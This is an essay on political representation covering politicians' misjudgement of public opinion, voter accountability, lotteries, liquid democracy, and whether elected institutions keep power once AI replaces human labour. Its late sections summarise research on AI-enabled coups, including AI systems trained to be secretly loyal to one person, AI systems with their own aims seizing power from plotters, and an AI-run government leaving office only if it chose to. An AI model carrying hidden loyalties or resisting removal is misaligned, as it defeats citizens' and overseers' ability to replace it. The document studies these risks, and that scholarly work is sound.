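Politicians who want to follow majority opinion first have to know what it is. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and compared the answers with a very large survey of the public. In the average district, about 84% supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians' average guess was 48%. On same-sex marriage, they guessed 50% when the true figure was 57%.

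Politicians of both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans were further off. They did know which districts were more liberal than others, so their errors were skewed rather than random. Broockman and Skovron suspect the bias comes from which constituents contact politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republican respondents were 39% more likely than Democratic ones to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion.

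Politicians outside the United States also misjudge public opinion. *Inaccurate Politicians* (Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 488 estimated general public support for about eight current proposals each, and they put the majority on the wrong side 29% of the time. Ordinary citizens given the same task were wrong about 34% of the time. The politicians' estimates of support were off by 17.6 percentage points on average and the citizens' by 20.9, while random guesses would have been off by about 30. Most of the politicians' mistakes about majorities were not close calls, since 70% concerned proposals on which at least 60% of people were on one side. Only about one in six of the politicians approached in Canada and Germany took part, but results were similar in Belgium, where about three-quarters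 did.

The University of Antwerp's *How accurate are politicians' estimations of public opinion?* reports that these politicians also tended to overestimate how right-wing the public was on economic and cultural issues, though not always on immigration, and to assume that voters agreed with them. Broockman and Skovron's explanation doesn't fit the four countries well, since conservatives there were generally no more likely than others to contact politicians, with pensions the main exception.

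*Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?* (2025) found no special skill at judging public opinion among party leaders, ministers, or colleagues whom other politicians had named as good judges of it, although many politicians believe that those at the top are better at this.

The evidence is mixed on whether better information changes what politicians do. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of New Mexico's state legislators poll results from their own districts before a vote on spending, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to look at opinion data for their districts, only 11% did, and they were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

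### Opinion and policy adjust to each other

Policy can still follow opinion if politicians notice when people want more of something or less of it, even if they get the percentages wrong. Soroka and Wlezien studied this in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), using decades of data on public spending and opinion in the United States, Britain and Canada. They compare the public to a thermostat. The demand for change, R, is the difference between the level of policy people want, P*, and the level they have, P:

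R = P* − P

Suppose people want defence spending of 100 and the government spends 80. The gap, R, is 20, and many people tell pollsters that the government should spend more. If spending rises to 95, R falls to 5 and fewer people say so, although nobody has changed their mind about the ideal level. Representation requires governments to respond to R and the public to notice when they have done so.

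Soroka and Wlezien found that governments and the public responded to each other, though not everywhere, and more on prominent issues than on obscure ones. Governments responded more strongly in the United States than in the two parliamentary systems. The public responded less where federalism made it hard to tell which government was doing what.

American opinion on immigration has recently followed much the same pattern. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024. Joe Biden was president for most of that time, and border crossings reached record levels. By mid-2025, a few months after Donald Trump returned to office and began a crackdown, the share had fallen to 30%. This one issue can't show how much people were reacting to policy and how much to news from the border.

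In the thermostat model, voters need only a rough sense of whether there is too much or too little of something. The model is of little use for measuring equality, because rich and poor people's opinions often rise and fall together, so a government that listened only to the rich could still appear to respond to everyone. The University of Antwerp's *POLPOP III*, a project planned for 15 countries in 2025, set out to test the politicians' side of the model by asking politicians which way public opinion is moving.

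### Sharks, droughts and bad governments

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think most accounts of democracy, even fairly modest ones, give voters too much credit. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that people mostly vote according to social identities, such as religion, race and inherited party loyalty, and then adopt their party's positions. In 1960, for example, many Catholics moved towards John F. Kennedy and many Protestants moved away from him because he was Catholic. The 1958 data also fit this view, since about 84% of votes came from people voting for their usual party.

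Achen and Bartels argue that voters are also poor at throwing out governments that do badly. This challenges the common reply that voters don't need to follow policy because they can remove such governments. Achen and Bartels estimate that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916, after shark attacks killed four people on the coast that summer. They also calculate that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes in 2000 because of droughts and floods. Their more important claim is that voters judge the economy by the last few months before an election and largely forget the rest of the term. If so, a government can win re-election after three bad years because the economy improved shortly before the vote.

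Later research casts doubt on the shark example. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The effect Achen and Bartels found in New Jersey also shrank when Fowler and Hall analyzed the data in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but one summer in one state is weak evidence for a general claim about voters.

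A different objection to the weather argument is that voters can reasonably judge a president's response to a storm, even though the president didn't cause it. Andrew Reeves and John Gasper found that American voters punished presidents and governors for storm damage, but reacted much more strongly to whether those officials sought or granted disaster aid. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argue on theoretical grounds that a disaster can reveal how competent a government is, so even a rational voter might change sides after one.

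The argument about identity is harder to answer. Experiments show people adopting positions because their party holds them. But people's group identity and their interests often favor the same party. Black Americans' loyalty to the Democrats is both a group identity and a sensible response to the two parties' records on civil rights since the 1960s. The claim that voters have short memories also holds up against most of these criticisms, and it should worry defenders of elections most.

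Voters do remove governments. In 2024, according to John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, the governing party lost vote share in every developed country that held a major national election. Many voters were angry about inflation, which had risen around the world under left-wing and right-wing governments. Some of those governments had surely handled it better than others, but even the ones that did lost vote share.

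Voters can be more selective about whom they remove when they learn something specific about an incumbent. Brazil's federal government audited randomly chosen towns and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with mayors whose audits came out after it. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, publication before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, and by more where a local radio station could spread the news. But in coordinated trials in several countries, which Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019, giving voters information about politicians' performance had no effect on average.

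Voters' power to remove governments is useful even when they use it clumsily, because a government that expects to be punished for any disaster has a reason to prevent the ones it can. The economist Amartya Sen observed that major famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press. Critics dispute some cases, but the contrast with famines under colonial and one-party rule is stark.

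### What an AI system would have to beat

An AI system could judge public opinion better than elected politicians do without being superintelligent. A well-run poll of 1,000 people usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure, while the politicians in Walgrave and colleagues' study were nearly 18 points off. The AI would mainly need to make good polling cheap enough for every district and every proposal. The obstacle is getting politicians to use the results, since 89% of the legislators in Kalla and Porter's study did not open the data.

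The other failures have less to do with information. A senator who votes with the party may know what the rest of the state thinks. A better estimate of poor people's preferences would not, by itself, give anyone in power a reason to act on them. Whoever paid for or controlled an AI adviser could use the same estimate to find out which unpopular policies they could get away with.

An AI-run government could act on its estimates directly, and it might serve the poor much better than Congress has. It could also avoid the obstacles that stop most popular changes in the United States. But those obstacles also stopped three-quarters of the changes that no income group wanted, so a government without them would depend far more on its own judgement being right. No country has run such a government, so we can't compare its adoption rates or mistakes with those of elected governments.

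These studies also suggest that elections have some effect. In 1958, members of Congress worried about how their voters would react, even when those voters knew almost nothing about Congress. Whether an AI system would have a comparable reason to consider voters' reactions depends on its design and on who can replace it.

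## Which features of representative government are essential, and which are contingent?

Congress has districts, parties, salaries, fixed terms and two chambers as well as elections. A representative government could probably do without some of these. A removal test helps to show which ones. We imagine removing one feature while keeping everything else, then ask which function would disappear and whether something else could supply it. If nothing else could, the feature is essential. In May 2020, for example, British MPs briefly voted from home because of the pandemic instead of walking through the lobbies at Westminster. Their votes counted the same, so walking through the lobbies is contingent.

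Most features are harder to judge because people first have to agree on what a feature is for. They often don't, partly because they disagree about why representation exists.

### A makeshift or an improvement?

On one view, representation is a substitute for citizens deciding for themselves, which they can't do because there are too many of them to meet. The political scientist Robert Dahl comes close to this view in *On Democracy* (1998). He thinks a committee or a very small town can be highly democratic with hardly any elected officials. In a country, he argues, citizens can control what the government does only by electing its top officials and dismissing them later, and he calls even this solution highly imperfect. What is feasible depends on technology, so on this view good enough technology could make representatives unnecessary.

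Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected representation in lawmaking, even as a practical compromise. In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of his *Social Contract* (1762), he argued that sovereignty is a matter of will, and that a will cannot be represented because it is either one's own or somebody else's. Deputies could be the people's stewards, but any law the people had not ratified in person was void. He wrote that the English were free only while they were electing Parliament. He allowed representation in the executive, which only applies the law, and he admitted that his rule seemed workable only in a very small state. By his standard, an AI system could run a town's planning office under rules the residents had approved, but it could not make the rules.

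Madison, by contrast, thought representation could work better than direct democracy. In *The Federalist 10* (1787) he argued that a small elected body would "refine and enlarge" public opinion, because its members might see the country's true interest more clearly and be slower to sacrifice it to a passing mood. He admitted that the opposite could happen if schemers won office and betrayed the voters. His remedy was a large country, partly because it would have more good candidates for each seat. If one person in a hundred would make a good representative, a republic of 20,000 people with 50 seats has four good candidates for each seat, while a republic of 20 million with 500 seats has 400. A large country also contains more competing groups, so a majority is less likely to unite against everyone else.

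The political theorist Bernard Manin, in *The principles of representative government* (1997), shows that this was a common view among the founders of modern representative government. Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading figure in the French Revolution, wanted government to become a profession because people in a commercial society were busy working and trading. Manin also has a good argument against the view that representation is a makeshift for countries too large for all their citizens to meet. A country's size doesn't explain why its citizens hold elections instead of drawing lots. Athens filled about 600 of its roughly 700 public offices by lot, and a lottery works just as well with millions of names.

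More recent theorists have found other advantages in representation. Pitkin thought that representing people requires judgement, so a device that only transmitted their wishes would not represent them. In *Is representative democracy really democratic?* (2008), an interview with Hélène Landemore, the political theorist Nadia Urbinati said that citizens in a direct democracy speak only for themselves, whereas representatives have to connect their supporters' views to the general interest. David Plotke argued in 1997 that the opposite of representation is exclusion rather than participation. Representatives can also make deals. A councillor could vote for the data centre in return for soundproofing, which residents couldn't do in a yes-or-no referendum.

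The case for AI proxies rests largely on the makeshift view. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts from the idea that representative democracy exists "because we can't all be in the room for every decision". It describes a hypothetical legislature in which millions of personal AI systems debate and vote. This would solve the problem if citizens' absence were the only one. But if representation also improves decisions, the proxies would have to do more than report what people already think. They might manage to bargain and weigh evidence, but then the proxies would learn from the debate while the citizens' own views stayed the same. The excerpt acknowledges this danger when it says that people form their preferences through education and discussion. Rousseau, who blamed the loss of liberty on citizens who "name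 deputies and stay at home", would have been harsher.

Manin is persuasive about what the founders intended, but their intentions don't show that the design worked. American legislators who badly underestimate their districts' support for background checks on gun sales, for example, have not refined public opinion. The view that representatives improve on public opinion is more convincing as a description of what they can do when they hear evidence and bargain in public.

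### Manin, Dahl and Przeworski on the essentials

Manin identifies four arrangements that every representative government has had since the eighteenth century:

- citizens elect those who govern at regular intervals
- those who govern keep some independence from voters' wishes
- citizens can express political opinions without government control
- public decisions have to survive debate.

He presents these as facts about institutions rather than as ideals, and finds that countries have adopted or abolished them together. The removal test could therefore mislead, because a feature may work only in combination with others. Elections, for example, are a poor check on a government that controls what people can say about it.

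Dahl starts from an ideal instead. He imagines several hundred people who form an association and agree to treat one another as equally qualified to make its decisions. Everyone must have an equal and effective chance to put their views to the others, an equal vote, and an equal chance to learn about the alternatives. The members must also control the agenda. Otherwise, Dahl points out, the largest property owners could let everybody vote freely but form a committee that decides what they vote on. His fifth criterion is that nearly all adult permanent residents have these rights.

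Dahl does not include elections among his five criteria. He treats them as an institution that large countries need to meet the criteria, so in principle something else could replace them. His imaginary association begins by agreeing that no member is so much wiser than the rest that that member's views should automatically prevail. A superintelligence would be that much wiser, although Dahl gives further arguments against rule by the wise in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989).

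The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), asks for much less. To him a democracy is a system in which competitive elections choose the rulers, and its great merit is that people can change governments without bloodshed. He supports this with a removal test of his own, in which he replaces the election with a coin toss. The losers might still accept the result, because they expect to win some later tosses. They compare what they can expect if they comply with what they can expect if they fight:

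(1 − x) + V > R

Here x is the winner's share of what the government can give out in one term, V is the present value to the losers of all later terms, and R is the expected value of rebelling.

Suppose a fair coin decides who governs each term, the winner takes 70% of that term's benefits, and both sides value each term at four-fifths of the one before. If the current term's benefits are worth 1, all the terms together are worth 5. The losing side gets 0.3 now and can expect 2 from later terms, for a total of 2.3. If it has an even chance of winning a war and keeping everything, fighting is worth 2.5 minus the damage it would suffer in the war. It will therefore accept defeat if that damage would exceed 0.2. If the winner rigs the coin so that incumbents win 90% of the time, the loser can expect a total of only about 1.94, and it will accept defeat only if the damage would exceed 0.56. So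 even rulers who care nothing for the losers have a reason not to rig the coin too heavily or take too much.

But under this system a good government is no more likely to stay in office than a bad one, so rulers have no reason to please voters. Voting gives them that reason. According to Przeworski, each side also learns from the vote how many people would oppose it in a fight, which helps to keep the peace. He adds that votes stop providing this information once fighting depends on professional soldiers and technology rather than on numbers.

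### Six functions

Together, these accounts describe six functions of representative government. Elections, the first of Manin's arrangements, let voters authorise rulers, hold them to account and replace them. The coin toss provides only replacement, which shows that replacement and accountability are separate functions. Responsiveness depends on citizens' freedom to express their wishes. Public debate provides deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before a decision and may change their minds. Dahl's criteria add political equality, including equal control of the agenda.

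| Function | What residents could ask about the data centre |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did we give anyone the right to decide this? |
| Responsiveness | Would the decision have changed if we had wanted something else? |
| Accountability | Does whoever decided have to explain it to us, and can we impose consequences? |
| Political equality | Did each of us have equal standing, including over the agenda? |
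| Deliberation | Did people with different views exchange reasons first? |
| Peaceful replacement | Can we remove whoever is in charge without force? |

Few of these theorists would accept the list as it is. Przeworski would keep authorisation and peaceful replacement and treat the rest as things people hope democracy will bring. He doubts that deliberation resolves much, because it can harden disagreements. Manin would say that elections fit badly with political equality, since candidates have to stand out to win. He calls representative government a mixture of democracy and rule by elites. Urbinati would add advocacy, meaning the work parties and associations do to press people's causes between elections.

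Madison would want protection for minorities, and the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill would want politics to educate the citizens who take part in it. Samuel Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, justifies democracy mainly as the system least likely to be captured by a single class, group or person. Resistance to capture is probably the best candidate for a seventh function. It isn't on the list because capture usually does its damage by undermining the other six, for example by making government respond only to the rich or by making rulers impossible to remove. Good decisions aren't on the list either, because a wise king could make them without representing anyone.

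### Districts, parties and professional politicians

Territorial districts are contingent. Edward I summoned knights from the counties because he governed England through counties, and later parliaments inherited the arrangement. Israel elects all 120 members of its parliament from national party lists, so Israelis have no local member. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rehfeld rejects constituencies based on where people live. Districts give people a particular representative to complain to, but an ombudsman or a good complaints office could handle many of those complaints. Removing districts can damage political equality if the voting rule stays the same. If the town abolished its wards and every resident could vote for every seat, a 55% majority could win all of them and leave the east side with none. Proportional representation would prevent this.

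Political parties came late, and few people welcomed them. Madison warned against factions in 1787, but within a decade he was helping Thomas Jefferson build what Dahl calls the first popularly based electoral party in the world. Dahl thinks small groups can do without parties, and the Pacific state of Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has none.

Nebraska shows what larger places might lose without parties. Its state legislature has been officially non-partisan since the 1930s. In 2002 the political scientists Gerald Wright and Brian Schaffner compared it with the partisan senate of neighbouring Kansas. Candidates in both states divided along party lines during campaigns, but in Nebraska these divisions largely disappeared when members voted on bills. Voters who chose a candidate for her general outlook therefore had little idea how she would vote. Nebraska's legislature has since become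 more partisan, still without official parties, which suggests that politicians recreate something like parties when they need allies. Urbinati thinks an assembly without parties would represent only its members' personal views. Good records of each member's votes, perhaps explained by an AI system, could replace much of the information voters get from party labels, but they would not create a majority that can pass a budget.

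Professional politicians are easier to do without, as New Hampshire's barely paid legislators show, but amateurs depend more on other people's expertise. Term limits in American states provide some evidence of this. In a survey of legislators in all fifty states, reported in 2006, John Carey and colleagues found that term limits shifted influence from legislative leaders to governors and the bureaucracy. Legislators under term limits were also less attentive to their districts. If a town replaced experienced councillors with newcomers every two years, the permanent planning staff would gain power, and so would an AI adviser with records of every previous case.

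### Terms and assemblies

Terms of office need a limit but not a fixed length, since many parliaments can call an election early. In 1641 the English Parliament made Charles I agree that nobody could dissolve it without its own consent. Its members avoided a general election until Oliver Cromwell's soldiers threw them out in 1653. A recall vote that citizens can trigger at any time could replace the limit, but only if the rulers can't block it, and an election deadline is harder to block.

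Term limits are less clearly essential. Przeworski found that about two-thirds of incumbent presidents who ran again won, and that most presidents left office because of term limits. Term limits therefore help replace rulers but weaken accountability, since a president who can't run again has less to fear from voters. He also found that democracies lasted longest when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two.

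Representative governments also differ in how many assemblies they have. *The Federalist 63* (1788), which historians usually attribute to Madison, argues for a senate as a "select and stable member of the government" to make policy less changeable. But New Zealand abolished its upper house in 1950 and Denmark in 1953, and both are still stable democracies. Courts, committees and a free press can also make a government reconsider its decisions.

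Giving planning, tax and roads to separate assemblies is riskier. In the town where party X won the election but party Y had the majority on every issue, three assemblies that followed the majority would give the same results as three referendums, and most residents would lose on most issues. A single council could find a bargain that gave each group what it cared about most, and it would have to pay for the bypass out of the taxes it had set. The town needs at least one body that can make such trade-offs, but if that body can overrule the three assemblies, it is in effect the council again.

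### Choosing by lot

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that elections fail to hold politicians accountable because voters know too little about what politicians do, while wealthy interests know a great deal and can help candidates win. In *Against Elections* (2014) and his book *Lottocracy* (2024), he proposes abolishing elections in favor of many single-issue legislatures, each with 300 members chosen by lottery from the adult population. These members would have no campaigns to fund. They would serve for three years, with a third leaving each year, and would hear from experts and consult the public before voting.

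The evidence on American politics supports much of his diagnosis. His system would also do well on descriptive representation. A group that makes up 10% of the population would have about 30 of the 300 seats, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 40. Everyone would have an equal but very small chance of serving. If the United States had 30 of these legislatures, they would need 3,000 new members a year, so fewer than one American in a thousand would ever serve.

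If a randomly chosen assembly made binding decisions, everyone else would have to obey people they did not choose and can't vote out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont calls this blind deference in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose 60% of a town opposes a data centre, and so does 60% of a randomly chosen assembly. After a month of hearings, 60% of the assembly supports it. Defenders of lotteries would say that the town would also support it if everyone had heard the evidence. But the assembly resembled the town only before the hearings, and a resident outside it can't tell whether she would have changed her mind too. Lafont would let such assemblies inform public debate or challenge the government's decisions, but leave binding decisions to institutions that citizens can influence.

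Voters defer to elected politicians too, and often know almost nothing about them. Lafont replies that voters can choose a party for its general direction and remove it later. This is a real difference, even though many voters use that power clumsily. Her objection would be stronger against a superintelligence, because the nurse could, with enough time, follow the reasons that persuaded a panel of her neighbours, but she might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons.

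Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* uses Pitkin's work to argue that an assembly that mirrors the public provides information about it, but the public hasn't authorised the members to act. The assembly may also have dissolved before anyone can complain. Urbinati fears that governments will use such bodies to legitimise policies while avoiding voters. But lotteries can coexist with accountability. In Athens, officials chosen by lot had their conduct examined at the end of their term, and courts could punish them. A modern lottery could copy this, but members who feared punishment for unpopular votes might lose some of the independence that makes Guerrero's proposal attractive.

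Authorisation is harder to supply. Citizens could approve the lottery in a referendum, but they would be authorising a procedure rather than anyone in particular, and people born later would need some way to withdraw that approval.

Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) answers some of these objections. She also wants randomly chosen assemblies at the centre of lawmaking, because elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and good at speaking. But in her system other citizens could propose laws and force a referendum on laws the assembly passes. This gives people outside the assembly some control, so their deference is less blind. It also brings back the problem of participation, because people with time and money are the most likely to organise a petition. The nurse would probably sign one but would be unlikely to start it.

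### Votes that people can take back

In liquid democracy, citizens can vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to anyone they trust, who can pass it on in turn. A nurse could give her vote on noise to a union colleague and her vote on tax to her cousin, and take back either at any time. There are no districts or terms, and the line between voters and representatives is blurred. The system does very well on authorisation, because each person chooses their own representative for each issue.

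The Pirate Party in Germany used a system like this for internal debates from 2010. Martin Haase, a linguistics professor who held no party office, became one of its most powerful members because so many people had delegated their votes to him. Christoph Kling and colleagues later analysed the party's voting data and found that members with many delegated votes usually voted with the majority, so they had less effect on outcomes than their votes made possible. That is reassuring about these members, but it would be little protection in a national system where power attracted more ambitious people.

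Delegation can also make decisions worse, even if everyone chooses a delegate wiser than themselves. Suppose 101 residents each have a 60% chance of being right about whether the site will run short of water, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, because the errors tend to cancel out. If they all pass their votes to a hydrologist who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70%. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia found in 2018 that limiting how many votes one delegate can collect helps. Such a limit would achieve little if the delegates were thousands of copies of the same AI model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

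Letting people take their votes back at any moment makes it harder for delegates to bargain. A delegate who agrees to an unpopular compromise on Monday may have no votes left on Tuesday, so other delegates have little reason to bargain with her. People who pass on their votes also need to see how their delegates use them, so delegates must give up the secret ballot, which makes them easier to bribe or threaten.

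Przeworski, in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), calls recall votes, term limits and randomly chosen assemblies without power to pass laws "palliatives". He thinks they may restore some confidence, but each of us must still be ruled by someone else, and every decision will displease some people. Guerrero and Landemore go further than these reforms, since they would give their assemblies real power. No country in modern times has run its national government by lottery or liquid democracy. Elections look contingent in theory, because other methods can perform each of their functions separately, but they remain the only tested way for a large country to combine authorisation, accountability and peaceful replacement.

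### Removing the humans

Human office-holders are so familiar that none of these lists includes them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, so Albanians who disliked its decisions could still blame a human politician and vote him out.

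Some functions of representation could survive without a human in office. Citizens could authorise an AI system by voting for it, and it could consult far more of them than any minister could. It might also preside over better debates than most councils hold. Accountability is less certain, because losing office may not matter to an AI system as it does to a politician.

Peaceful replacement requires humans outside the office who can remove its holder, whether that holder is a human or an AI. In Przeworski's account, election losers get another chance to win because the winners have something to fear from denying them one. An AI-run government with nothing to fear from its citizens could keep holding elections, but it would leave office after a loss only if it chose to.

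## Would elected institutions keep real power once governments no longer need people's labour?

A human government could also have nothing to fear from its citizens if AI did the work it now needs them to do. According to the leverage argument, rulers have shared power partly because they needed ordinary people's cooperation, which people could withhold.

| What citizens supply | How they can withhold it | What could replace them |
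|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes | Refuse or evade | Taxes on AI companies' profits |
| Armed force | Disobey orders | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Administration | Delay, leak or resign | AI officials |

If AI supplied all four, people could still vote, but a government that ignored the result or quietly got around it would risk much less than one does now.

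Something similar could happen in the town if the data centre came to pay most of the local tax, because councillors would then have a strong reason to please its owner. Residents could still vote them out, since the national government would enforce the result, but there is no higher authority to enforce the result of a national election.

### Why elites extended the vote

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson gave the best-known formal version of this idea in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it by giving up less.

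In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor can't revolt, but occasionally, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump, they can. The rich could promise them future payments, but the poor wouldn't believe the promise because they know the payments will stop once the danger of revolt has passed. Giving them the vote is more credible because it lets them set taxes every year, including years when they can't revolt.

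Let T be what the poor gain in a year from taxing the rich, q the probability that revolt is possible in any later year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The two offers are worth:

Vote: T / (1 − β)

Payments only when revolt is possible: T + βqT / (1 − β)

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 10, β is 0.9 and a revolt would be worth 50 to the poor. The vote is then worth 100 to them. If revolt is possible in only one year in ten, the payments are worth 19, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the payments are worth 82, and the elite can keep power by paying.

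People who can threaten revolt nearly all the time may never get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state under Bismarck and kept a weak parliament. They later corrected the proposition behind this result. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, treats reform as a matter of degree, whereas the original model allowed only full democracy or none.

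The historical evidence is reasonably good, though not for every reform. The Hyde Park riots of 1866 came a year before the act that increased the British electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden's Conservatives conceded reform in November 1918, amid labour protests at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany. The evidence for the British reform of 1832 is more doubtful. Acemoglu and Robinson rely partly on statements by the prime minister, Earl Grey, and *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that they misread them.

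Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, rather than politicians' statements, to measure how threatened each European elite would have felt between 1820 and 1938. Their results fitted the theory, and they also found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform.

### What automated policing would change

The next example also uses invented figures. Suppose sharing power would cost an elite 20, and a successful revolt would cost it 60. If a revolt has a 0.5 probability of succeeding, the elite's expected loss from refusing is 30, so it concedes. If automated policing cuts the probability to 0.2, the expected loss is 12 and the elite refuses. The elite's choice changes when the probability falls below one third. (In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model every attempted revolt succeeds, so this is a simplification of their idea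 rather than a case of it.)

The example treats policing as free. If policing cost 10, the elite would lose 22 in all by refusing, so it would still concede. The cost of repression therefore matters as much as its effectiveness, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, as quoted on the blog *Thought Provokers*, lists repression, concessions and democracy as an elite's options.

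Existing democracies already share power, so the question is whether anyone could take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their 2000 model that no one can, arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have votes and have formed parties. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they allow the rich to mount coups against a democracy that taxes them, and find that democracy is less secure in very unequal countries. AI could both increase inequality and make coups easier.

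If citizens have leverage now and expect to lose it, a promise of generous payments after automation is the kind of promise that the poor in the model were right to distrust. Citizens would do better to ask for something that a later government would find hard to reverse, such as direct ownership of shares in AI companies, though a government that no longer needed them might take the shares too.

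### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without anyone planning it. Governments would automate because their rivals were doing so and AI officials would be faster and cheaper than human ones. As more revenue came from AI companies, governments would have less reason to educate people or help them prosper. AI-equipped police could predict protests and stop them before they put pressure on anyone. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

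In the milder version of their scenario, crime falls, public services improve and people keep voting, but important decisions no longer depend on voters or even politicians. In the harsher one, people lose basic freedoms and may struggle to feed themselves. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence it too. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people with less money would fund fewer independent news outlets, think tanks and universities.

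The incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe are plausible, but it's hard to know how much of governments' present good behaviour depends on needing people. Part of the difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human labour.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think the balance of power between state and society could shift in either direction. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's later idea of a "narrow corridor", in which freedom survives only while the two are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. The paper also cites research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

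Human officials also soften the law by not enforcing all of it. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had learned from human drivers. Bullock and colleagues worry that "artificial bureaucrats" could enforce every law this strictly, including those that people tolerate only because officials rarely apply them. But citizens could also use AI to organise, make deals and hide what they were doing, and billions of AI agents might do more than a state could track. Whether this would offset the state's advantages depends largely on who has the better systems and the computing power to run them.

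The philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. These scenarios contain many feedback loops that make things worse, but hardly anyone in them fights back. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to provoke conflicts that could redirect or reverse its adoption.

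This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as inevitable. However, strikes and protests work best while a government still needs the people taking part. People may well change the outcome if they resist early, but they will have far less leverage once AI has replaced them. Jedlička's argument is therefore better evidence that people can avoid disempowerment than that they could undo it.

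### How a small group could seize power

A coup could remove elected institutions much faster. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought that AI could reduce that number to almost none.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson distinguishes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert an existing military that relied on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts, agencies and other bodies that limit the leader's power. Someone at an AI company could also train a system to be secretly loyal to them. If the armed forces later adopted that system, the loyalty might go unnoticed until that person exploited it.

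The elected leader's route is probably the hardest to stop in time, since each step might be legal and popular. It could also follow from gradual disempowerment. A government that had replaced most of its officials with AI only to save money would still have removed many of the people who might have obstructed a coup.

People planning such a coup would also be taking a risk. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems with power and couldn't easily use humans to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters might lose power to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that surveillance could also expose a plot, although the same tools could help a regime entrench itself. Surveillance would be little help if the plotters ran it.

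### Oil states, Norway and pensioners

Oil-rich states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue and similar income and can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families. In Kuwait, the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaiti citizens still receive generous public services, so people who lose leverage may live comfortably but have little say in how long that lasts.

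When Norway struck oil in 1969, all its adults had been able to vote for more than fifty years, and it had strong parties, unions and courts. It has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It puts its oil revenue into a public investment fund and spends only a small part each year. This is good evidence that institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and depends on them as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI could take over all of those roles.

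Political scientists also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments less likely to become democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

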